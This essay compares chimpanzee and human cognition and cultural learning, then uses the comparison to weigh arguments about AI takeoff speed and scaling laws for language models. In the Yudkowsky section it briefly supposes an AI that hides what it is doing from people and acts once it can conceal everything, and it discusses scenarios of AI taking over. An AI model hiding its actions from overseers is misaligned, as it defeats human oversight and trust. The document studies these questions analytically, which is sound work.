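Later experiments dealt with similar objections to research on imitation. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reports that apes still didn't copy unfamiliar actions when the demonstrator was a trained ape, and that children still copied when researchers tested them behind bars. People can train apes to imitate, so the difference between apes and children may lie in what they do spontaneously.

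The chimpanzees had an advantage in age. They were ten years old on average, so their physical reasoning was close to mature, whereas the children's had years left to develop. Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos, all between two and four years old. At two, they did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead and the apes had hardly improved. The children already led on social tasks at two, and their lead grew. The tie in 2007 was therefore partly due to the ages the researchers chose. The 2014 study doesn't show whether the four-year-olds had better brains for physical problems or had benefited from two more years of talking to people.

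The battery may also be too crude to detect differences in physical reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 13 macaques and 5 baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*. Chimpanzees, despite their much larger brains, beat the macaques only in tasks on space and tool use. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If the battery can hardly separate chimpanzees from macaques or ravens, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two reason equally well.

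### Ayumu and the numbers

To show that chimpanzees can outdo humans, people most often cite a result from Kyoto University. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then showed five numerals for a fraction of a second before covering them with white squares, which the chimpanzee had to touch in the order of the hidden numerals.

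Nine university students became less accurate as the viewing time fell from 650 to 210 milliseconds, the latter being too short to move the eyes around the screen. A young chimpanzee, Ayumu, did about equally well at every viewing time and clearly beat the students at the shorter ones. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have an extraordinary memory for numerals, better than that of human adults.

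But Silberberg and Kearns (2009) pointed out that Ayumu had already had many sessions with similar tasks, whereas each student took a single test session. Collins reports in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that they found people could match him after moderate practice. Cook and Wilson (2010) had two people practise with five digits for 300 blocks of 50 trials, or 15,000 trials each. In their last four blocks, one scored 100% and the other 98%. Practice at 650 milliseconds was enough to improve their performance at 210.

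Ayumu's ability is still impressive, and it shows that a brain a quarter the size of ours can do this task very well. But the comparison gives no evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. Because trained people score nearly 100%, the task also can't measure how much better than chimpanzees they could be.

The Kyoto chimpanzees also needed a lot of help to learn an order that people pick up as children. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) extended the sequence of numerals to 19 in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*. Three mother-and-child pairs each came to the test booths on 477 to 630 days over nearly four years. One chimpanzee, Pal, mastered the two-digit numerals perfectly. No chimpanzee or child could have invented those numerals alone, and most children learn them from other people outside a laboratory.

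### Building on what others know

Chimpanzees learn from each other, but cumulative culture might set humans apart. In cumulative culture, knowledge and technique build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested for the beginnings of this with a puzzle box that had three stages, each giving a better reward than the one before. Participants could build on one solved stage to reach the next, and could learn by watching others.

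Dean's team gave the box to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the final stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin did. The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and shared their rewards, while the team saw no such teaching or sharing among the chimpanzees or monkeys. Children who received more of this help got further. This is only a correlation, and more able children might have attracted more help, but it fits the view that the children did better because they learned together.

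More recent experiments show that other animals can learn things they don't work out for themselves. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open and put the ball inside. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 other chimpanzees learned to use the machine over the next two months. Each of the 14 had watched at least nine successes from close by, but another chimpanzee watched 406 successes and never learned.

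Some researchers think apes reinvent their skills instead of copying them. In their view, a chimpanzee may learn from others where to look or which object to use, but works out the technique alone. The Zambian result makes that harder to believe, though van Leeuwen and colleagues accept that the chimpanzees may have copied only some of these cues and not the full method.

Even bumblebees, with brains of roughly a million neurons, passed a similar test. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built boxes that opened only if a bee pushed a blue tab and then a red one. No bee in three colonies opened a box in 12 or 24 days of access. When untrained bees foraged alongside a trained bee, 5 of 15 learned to open it. So learning something too hard to discover alone doesn't require a large brain. But people had to teach the first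 bees, using an extra reward for the blue tab, and no bee improved on the method. Like the Zambian experiment, this one tested whether a skill would spread, not whether it would improve over generations.

The best evidence for accumulation among wild chimpanzees is indirect. In 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic links and foraging habits at 35 sites across Africa, as the University of Zurich describes in *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*. Some chimpanzees use several tools in turn, such as a strong stick to dig down to a termite nest and a brush-tipped stem to fish the termites out. These toolsets were the habits most strongly associated with past migration between groups that now live far apart, as we would expect if chimpanzees seldom invented them and mostly passed them on. Where other sites had simpler versions, the genetic links suggested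 that the complex toolsets had developed from them. The team calls this an early stage of cumulative culture, but researchers cannot check the sequence against old tools because sticks rot.

The difference between chimpanzees and humans therefore looks more like one of degree than it did in 2012. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) identifies the main differences as how faithfully animals copy, and how often and quickly new behaviour arises and spreads. A difference of degree can still have large effects if improvements accumulate in one species and are mostly lost in the other.

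### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich think humans differ from apes mainly in how well they learn from others. On this view, which Herrmann's team calls the cultural intelligence hypothesis, most of the visible gap between the species is accumulated knowledge. A child uses early social skills to acquire language, tools and numbers, and these then improve the child's thinking about everything else. Herrmann and colleagues predict that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, a prediction nobody could ethically test.

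In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich supports the hypothesis with stories of explorers who got into trouble in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people also ate, but apparently didn't prepare it safely, and they died. The explorers had brains as large as the local people's, but lacked the knowledge those people had built up over generations.

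Henrich's most disputed example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but had largely stopped doing both by about 3,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argued that the population was too small to preserve difficult skills.

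In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average change in skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the model, and β is how much learners vary. Skill increases only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

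If α is nine times β, skills accumulate only in populations above about 4,500, so a population of 4,000 gradually loses them. If people copied slightly better and α fell by 10%, the minimum would drop to about 1,850, and the same 4,000 people would gain skill every generation. A small improvement in learning can therefore move a society from stagnation to continued advance, with no further change in anyone's brain.

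Henrich's mechanism is plausible, but Tasmania isn't a clear example of it. The anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment, and that people may have given up fish because other food was a better use of their time. Some of the tools they lacked may have been invented on the mainland after the sea rose. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) also object that the model assumes learners can identify and copy the best person, and they find little evidence that population size explains the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools. In Henrich's favour, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones, though they compared only ten societies.

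### The case for general ability

The opposing view is that people learn so well from others because they are more intelligent in general. To copy a technique properly, a learner has to remember several steps, work out which of them matter and understand what the other person is trying to achieve. Somebody also has to invent the technique first. Social learning may therefore be one of many abilities that a better brain makes possible, rather than a separate skill that explains people's other abilities.

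Several results fit this view. The children in Herrmann's study were better than the apes at holding back a mistaken response, and in all three species, individuals who were better at this also scored higher on physical tasks but not on social ones. In Hare's comparison of 36 species, those with larger brains had more self-control. Hare told Edge that species with more varied diets did too, but that there was no evidence of this for species with more complex social lives. If social life had driven the evolution of intelligence, we might have expected the reverse.

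Tests on two-year-olds also can't reveal differences between humans and chimpanzees that appear later. Human adults can reason about hypothetical situations, follow long chains of argument and see that two unlike situations share the same structure. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's Mistake* that no other animal reasons about such abstract relations, and that this difference explains human abilities well beyond the social ones. Defenders of the cultural intelligence hypothesis reply that adults acquire much of this reasoning through language and schooling. No experiment has separated the effects of this learning from those of innate ability.

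Culture and general ability may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Under similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own. Forss and colleagues suggest that evolution favours better general learning in a more sociable species, since many of the same mental processes help an animal learn from others and by itself. Two species can differ for many reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive. But if the explanation applies to human ancestors, there may be no clear answer to whether culture or general ability came first.

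### What this implies for returns to compute

If accumulated knowledge explains most of the gap in achievement, the returns to one brain's computation are much less steep than they look. Suppose again that humans achieve a thousand times as much as chimpanzees with 7.5 times the training compute, and that achievement is the product of individual ability and accumulated knowledge.

| Part of the gap due to accumulated knowledge | Part due to individual ability | Exponent of a power law in compute |
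|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | 3.4 |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.1 |
| 333 times | 3 times | 0.5 |

In the last row, returns to compute are sublinear, even though the difference in achievement is as large as before. We can't tell from the experiments which row is closest to the truth, because scores on these tests aren't on a ratio scale and nobody has measured adult humans and apes on a common one.

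Henrich's model also shows why the rise of culture looks like a threshold effect. Once a population passes the critical size, knowledge keeps growing, but further increases in population bring diminishing returns. Each doubling of N adds the same amount, about 0.69β, to the gain in skill per generation. The dramatic change comes when gains begin to outweigh losses, and it happens in the population rather than in an individual brain.

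General ability could still have brought humans past that threshold. If larger brains made people better at learning from each other, extra computation helped cause the leap. The two accounts differ more on what further computation would do. If the leap came mostly from culture, it was probably the one-time gain that Yudkowsky raised as an objection to his own argument. If it came mostly from general reasoning, further increases in computation might keep bringing large gains, though these experiments give no evidence that the gains would be exponential.

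## Whether the chimpanzee comparison carries over to AI

Even if extra computation caused the human leap, AI might not repeat it. The argument that it could has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The biological change that separated humans from other apes was small.
2. It brought an enormous gain in ability.
3. AI can go through a change of similar size quickly.
4. So AI may make a similar leap, and make it quickly.

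If we measure the change in compute, the third premise is easy to defend. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it takes about a year to match the difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans, and about 18 months to match the estimated 7.5-fold difference in their training compute. But this growth has continued for a decade, and few people would say that AI has made ten leaps as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. The argument therefore needs one particular increase to have an unusually large effect. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with GPT-3, which had about a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-2. Most increases of that size might bring modest improvements, while one might produce an AI that could take over the world.

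The argument also assumes that the human leap came from a general feature of intelligence, not from the particular way humans evolved. Most critics attack this assumption. Christiano says that natural selection and AI developers favour different things. Vinding (*Chimps, Humans, and AI*, 2020) and Pope (*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*) argue that AI can't repeat the leap because the leap's causes were peculiar to human history. Supporters of the cultural intelligence hypothesis doubt the second premise if it refers to individuals, since they think most of the gain belongs to societies.

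The first premise is less certain than it looks. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that people have evolved for about ten thousand generations in societies shaped by culture. Distinctive human traits, such as children's capacity to absorb knowledge, may therefore be results of the leap rather than its cause. We can measure how modern humans differ from chimpanzees, but not how much of that difference existed when the leap began.

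### The case for a threshold

In a 2008 passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes, Yudkowsky made an argument that doesn't rely on brain size. He wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, and he compared crossing it to adding the last gear to a machine, which makes the machine far more powerful.

He gave a fuller version in a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Human ancestors evolved to chip handaxes, carry water and outwit each other. They were never selected for skill in nuclear physics, chemistry or metallurgy, yet the same kind of brain could learn all three. Selection works by adding genes, and it didn't add many between chimpanzees and humans. So, he argued, some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must improve its performance in many fields at once. If evolution could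 produce that addition without foresight, AI developers might find it too.

This is good evidence that such a design exists, but it doesn't show how close AI is to it or whether more compute would be enough to reach it. In Yudkowsky's own example, the missing piece is an algorithm. Chimpanzees already have perception, memory and concepts, and adding the ability to reflect on these produces a human. Compute matters more once developers have a working mind. He says they could then make it a hundred times larger and run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster, which evolution couldn't do with a human brain.

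Shulman argues that the pressures that kept animals from becoming more intelligent don't apply to machines, and his argument doesn't depend on a missing piece. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that a neural network can spend a long time learning without being eaten by a predator. Shulman agreed, and added that AI is being developed in an economy with jobs such as software engineering, which reward thinking far more than strong muscles or a good immune system.

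Shulman also compared longer childhoods with larger training runs. An animal may die at any time, so its chance of surviving childhood falls exponentially as childhood gets longer, whereas the cost of adding chips to a training run rises almost in proportion to their number. Researchers at DeepMind have worked out how much data a model of a given size should learn from. Shulman says that by their rule every animal is badly under-trained, and a brain as large as ours should ideally have many millions of years of education.

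Shulman's argument supports the third premise more than the conclusion. If nothing holds AI back, developers can keep adding compute, but we still don't know how much ability each addition will bring.

### Christiano's objection

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that chimpanzees evolved to survive and reproduce as chimpanzees, and that skill at technology, science or accumulating culture made little difference to that. Evolution could therefore have left simple ways of improving those skills unused for millions of years. He accepts that the comparison would be powerful if natural selection had favoured technological ability all along, because it would then suggest that tripling a system's compute, with a little fine-tuning, could transform what it can do.

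Natural selection also favours traits that help now, even if others would help descendants more in a million years. An individual who passes on knowledge may gain little from it, even if the group gains a great deal. Traits under selection tend to change gradually, while others can change suddenly as side effects.

Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. An ordinary company wouldn't make that mistake, because it cares about sales from the start. AI developers likewise care about usefulness from the start, so they should find simple ways to improve it early. An AI at the equivalent of the chimpanzee stage would already be doing valuable work, unlike a chimpanzee.

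From this, Christiano predicts that the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is "slow" only compared with Yudkowsky's view. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agrees that ability should follow a somewhat different curve if developers select for general intelligence directly, and he finds it very plausible that AI will become general while still simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he says Christiano has explained away the only curve we have observed and assumed a smooth one in its place. If an early general AI looks exciting, someone may soon give it a hundred times the compute, and Christiano's argument doesn't guarantee years of gradual progress after that.

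He also argues that a system can have most of the technology without having much of the effect. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. Similarly, a year before Bitcoin, no digital currency with 95% of its ideas was handling 10% as many transactions.

Examples like these can support either side, since Christiano can point to ships, computers and chess programs, which improved gradually. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* examines why some technologies advance suddenly. Guns improved step by step over centuries. Aeroplanes arrived suddenly, partly because so few people were working on flight that one small team could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly despite an enormous effort, because a chain reaction doesn't happen unless every part is in place. AI now attracts far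 too much effort to resemble early flight. A sudden jump in AI would therefore require general intelligence to resemble nuclear weapons, with most of its value depending on having every part in place.

In some of Yudkowsky's other examples, an AI's ability could improve smoothly while its effects arrived all at once. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act. This is a serious point about how much warning people would get, but it doesn't show that returns to compute are steep.

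Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions on which they disagreed. Christiano expected revenue from Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code, to climb quickly to some starting level below $10 million a year, then double every year. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. His theory is about what happens after a threshold, so it rules out little beforehand. Christiano's theory could be proved wrong sooner, and he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI research spending jumped from $100 billion in total to a trillion dollars in a single year.

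Three months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for top school students. Astral Codex Ten gives the deadline as "before 2025" and says Yudkowsky thought a win was only slightly more likely than Christiano did. An AI missed a gold medal by one point in 2024, and two reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Who won the bet depends on its exact terms, but their probabilities were so close that the result would provide little evidence for or against the chimpanzee comparison.

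### Ngo's critique

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's objection into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along. The second is that developers, unlike evolution, will keep making whatever changes make their AI more capable. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 30%. If the objection needs both claims and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of succeeding. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments were speculative and covered a small part of the question.

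To assess the first claim, Ngo asks whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Ngo offers three explanations for why they have so little of it:

| Why chimpanzees have so little culture | Ngo's probability | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Culture brings little benefit until other abilities are good enough | 40% | Yudkowsky |
| Culture would have helped, but natural selection missed it | 45% | Christiano |
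| Cultural skills are complex and depend on other skills evolving first | 15% | Yudkowsky |

Simple arithmetic supports the first explanation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, it takes an average of 1/(1 − p) learners for someone to get it wrong. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles that number from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% makes it 100. If a species' copying improved steadily, culture would be useless to it for a long time and then suddenly very valuable. This doesn't depend on how selection works, so an AI could show the same pattern.

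The second explanation fits the difficulty of evolving a trait that is useful only when two individuals take part. Talking is no use without a listener, who in turn risks being deceived. But chimpanzees cooperate in other ways, and language could have started among relatives, who have less reason to deceive each other. Ngo still finds it plausible that breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills over a few thousand years would give them useful ones.

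One reader objected that Ngo was asking the wrong question. A physics student who starts abstract algebra late may learn it very quickly, and someone who tested only algebra would see a sudden leap. But the student was trying to learn physics, so it would be odd to say they had been overlooking algebra. It would be just as odd to say that evolution overlooked culture, because it wasn't selecting for culture. On this view, all that matters is whether developers select for intelligence, and they plainly do.

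Ngo's doubts about the second claim are harder to dismiss. Developers can also overlook simple improvements, as most AI researchers did when they neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. If a good idea brings more benefit with more compute, discovering it late will cause a bigger jump than discovering it early. Developers also can't always train directly for what they want. They trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that useful skills would follow, much as technology followed from skills that evolved for other purposes.

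That example weakens the contrast between evolution and AI development but doesn't remove it. Even when developers train a model on a stand-in for usefulness, they test the result on real work and drop what doesn't sell, whereas evolution had no comparable test of whether apes were getting closer to building a spacecraft.

### AI begins with human culture

Vinding says the difference between modern humans and chimpanzees is, in an important sense, "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". People who already build on their ancestors' knowledge can get better at it, but they can't start doing it a second time. "Zero" overstates the contrast, since the experiments show that chimpanzees have some culture, though their knowledge barely accumulates.

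Pope describes the leap in terms of two kinds of learning. Natural selection changes genes slightly from one generation to the next. A brain learns far faster, but genes don't pass on what it learns, so before culture nearly all of that learning was lost at death. When people began to pass on knowledge through language and teaching, it could accumulate, and progress sped up without any comparable change in genes. AI training has never had this problem. Each step changes the network's parameters, and the next step continues from there, so there is no large amount of lost learning that a change like culture could start to preserve.

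AI also has plenty to learn from. Early humans had little shared knowledge, so getting better at learning from others gained them little, and because they were poor at it, knowledge didn't build up. Once knowledge and learning ability both began to improve, each sped up the other. A language model starts with a vast collection of human writing, so any improvement in its ability to use that writing lowers its loss immediately. Its supply of human knowledge won't suddenly surge along the way, at least until AI itself produces a large share of new knowledge.

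This is a strong objection to expecting the same leap again, but a weaker one to the general idea of thresholds, because human progress sped up more than once. Farming societies outgrew all earlier ones long after people had language and culture. The start of culture can't explain that second acceleration by itself, and larger, denser populations are a more likely cause.

### Thresholds that only AI could cross

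AI might have thresholds of its own. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* lists four abilities that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought AI still needed: understanding language as people do, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action and managing its own thinking. Christiano would expect an AI with three of the four to be quite useful, while Yudkowsky and his colleagues would expect it to be far less capable than one with all four.

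Cumulative learning is a likely place for a threshold because machines could do it very differently from people. A person needs years to teach a skill, and the pupil never learns it exactly, whereas a developer can copy a trained network perfectly in minutes. In Ngo's arithmetic, perfect copying makes p equal to 1, so the chain never breaks. In Henrich's model of culture, it sets the loss term α to zero, so skill rises in a population of any size, as long as the copies then learn different things.

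But copying one network doesn't combine what many networks have learned. If a thousand copies of an AI each learn something different, duplicating the best one discards what the other 999 learned. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so what it learns in use reaches later users only through written notes or further training. A reliable way to merge these lessons could let AI improve continuously instead of through occasional updates. This would be a threshold in Henrich's sense, where gains in knowledge start to outweigh losses.

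The ability to learn on the job might still arrive gradually. Notes and retraining already provide part of it, and Christiano would expect an AI that learns poorly at work to come before one that learns well. The progress of language models doesn't settle whether the change will be gradual. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict text. Gwern replied that no one had been able to tell from those scores when a model would become useful.

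### From mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky also thinks people overestimate the gap between an average person and Einstein. Measured by neurons, brain structure or evolutionary time, that gap is tiny compared with the one between a mouse and a chimpanzee, yet we tend to imagine the two are about equal. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from average person to Einstein in a day.

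Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found this convincing until he saw data that the researcher Katja Grace had collected. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he reports that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. In Go, the best program of 1997 needed an enormous handicap to beat an 11-year-old. The last stage was quick. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano attributes that jump to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, which can't happen again where large laboratories already compete.

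We can also measure the human range in compute, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Thompson and colleagues found that tenfold more computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess. A casual player rated 1200 is almost 1,700 points below Magnus Carlsen's peak, a gap of about seven tenfold increases. At that rate, going from the casual player's level to Carlsen's takes about ten million times the compute, compared with the estimated factor of 7.5 between chimpanzees and humans. The human range in chess is therefore not tiny when measured in compute, although better algorithms can reduce the amount needed.

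Alexander considers several explanations for such a wide range:

- Grace suggests that harmful mutations keep damaging human brains, so people vary a lot. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse without showing how hard it would be to improve.
- The brain didn't evolve for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose powerful computer is locked so that it only runs the game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she has to build a very slow one out of the game's blocks.
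- An AI may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its overall performance falls within the human range.

None of these fully satisfied him. Driving, for example, relies on vision and movement, which brains did evolve for, yet when he wrote, self-driving cars had stalled between the worst and best human drivers.

Alexander thought another explanation fitted the data better, that humans may be so far above other animals that the differences between people are large too. Suppose a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI takes five years to reach 20 and continues at the same pace, it needs another 45 years to reach 200. Progress through the human range would be slow, but the second premise of the chimpanzee argument would be stronger, because evolution would have raised intelligence enormously in a short time.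 He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

AI has recently improved much faster in mathematics than in chess. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* rates each AI by how rare an American would have to be to match it, out of the roughly 4.1 million people born in the country each year.

| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | First AI to match it |
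|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, a national contest | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 |
| A place on the IMO team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | AlphaProof, 2024 |
| IMO gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
| Perfect IMO score | one every two years | 1 in 8 million | Celia and dots-note 3.0, 2026 |

These rarities exaggerate some of the differences in ability, because a national team has only six places no matter how many students are good enough, and most people never enter such contests. The table also starts well above the average person's ability. Still, AI went from the level of a strong student to a perfect score in about two years, which is two tenfold increases in effective compute at the recent rate.

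AI passed through recognisable stages on the way. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the best students were still ahead in 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that the two companies' systems each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* shows that the five problems they solved were rated between 5 and 25 for difficulty, while the one they failed was rated 50. The near-perfect score therefore hid a large gap, which AI closed within a year.

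Research is a harder test than a contest. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years, as the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out (quoted in Willison, 2025). By mid-2026, Nature reported, an OpenAI chatbot had solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In mathematics, the upper part of the human range was narrow, as Yudkowsky's picture implies. But different systems reached the successive levels, as Christiano would expect, and no single small addition took AI from the bottom of the range to the top.

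## Controlled experiments on scaling language models

The AI systems that went from a place on an olympiad team to a perfect score differed in their methods as well as their compute, so we can't tell from their results what compute did by itself. Scaling experiments isolate the effect of compute by keeping the model design and training procedure fixed. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a curve to the results.

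### The first scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the team measured each model's loss on pages it hadn't seen. The compute for a training run is roughly

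C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and in another four when training corrects the prediction.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. Size, data and compute mattered much more. With the best division of compute between size and data, the team found that

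loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5% (e⁻³). Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 2.67 and raise that probability to about 7%. Kaplan and colleagues describe these returns as diminishing.

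They also explained why the law couldn't hold forever. It implies that enough compute would take loss to zero, but no model can predict text perfectly, because a writer can continue most sentences in several ways. They found that their formulas contradict each other beginning at about 10²⁴ operations, and expected the formulas to fail there or earlier. They warned that this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

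### A floor under the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is and however much data it is trained on. The second and third terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too little data. They estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

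Their results also changed how developers divide compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower this rate on a schedule as training proceeds. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved.

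To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected this law too, in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the numbers too far, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The team's margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit puts the floor at 1.82 and the exponents at 0.35 and 0.37. It also supports the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla followed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points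 out that this rule minimises loss only for a given training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

The floor strongly affects the apparent returns. If developers divide compute optimally, the corrected formula implies that the excess loss (the part above the floor) falls as C^(−0.18). The table compares this with a power law that starts from the same point but has no floor and an exponent of 0.05. Nearly all the runs used for the fit took fewer than 10²² operations, so the lower rows are extrapolations.

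| Training compute (operations) | Loss with a floor of 1.82 | Excess over the floor | Loss with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.32 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.06 | 1.35 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.84 | 0.03 | 1.07 |

When the formula includes a floor, a millionfold increase in compute lowers total loss by only 14%, but it cuts the excess above the floor to about a twelfth. Halving that excess takes about 50 times the compute. The original fit gives about 90 times, which matches the figure Fogelson and colleagues used for halving a model's error rate. The two laws conflict less than the table suggests. On the corrected formula, total loss falls with an exponent of about 0.05 at around 10²⁰ operations, which is within the range that Kaplan's team studied. The decline slows only as loss approaches the floor.

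Recent studies confirm that the fitted exponent depends on whether the formula includes a floor. In one set of models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving the floor out changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the fit much worse. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a case in which including it raises the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120. The same paper describes the best-known success of these laws, in which OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

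None of these exponents is close to 1. If we define ability as one divided by the excess loss, it grows as compute to the power 0.18, so ten times the compute multiplies ability by only 1.5. Measured by loss, the returns to compute are strongly sublinear.

### Why loss isn't ability

A model can learn a skill such as arithmetic while its loss barely changes, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If the probability that a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 100%, its average loss falls by only 0.0023, or about a tenth of one per cent. Kaplan and colleagues compared the fall in loss to economic growth, which can look smooth while particular technologies transform the economy.

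*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites studies in which loss kept improving while task performance stalled, and some benchmarks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Forecasters therefore often work in two steps, predicting loss from compute and then using an S-shaped curve to convert loss into a test score. The second step is less reliable because two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

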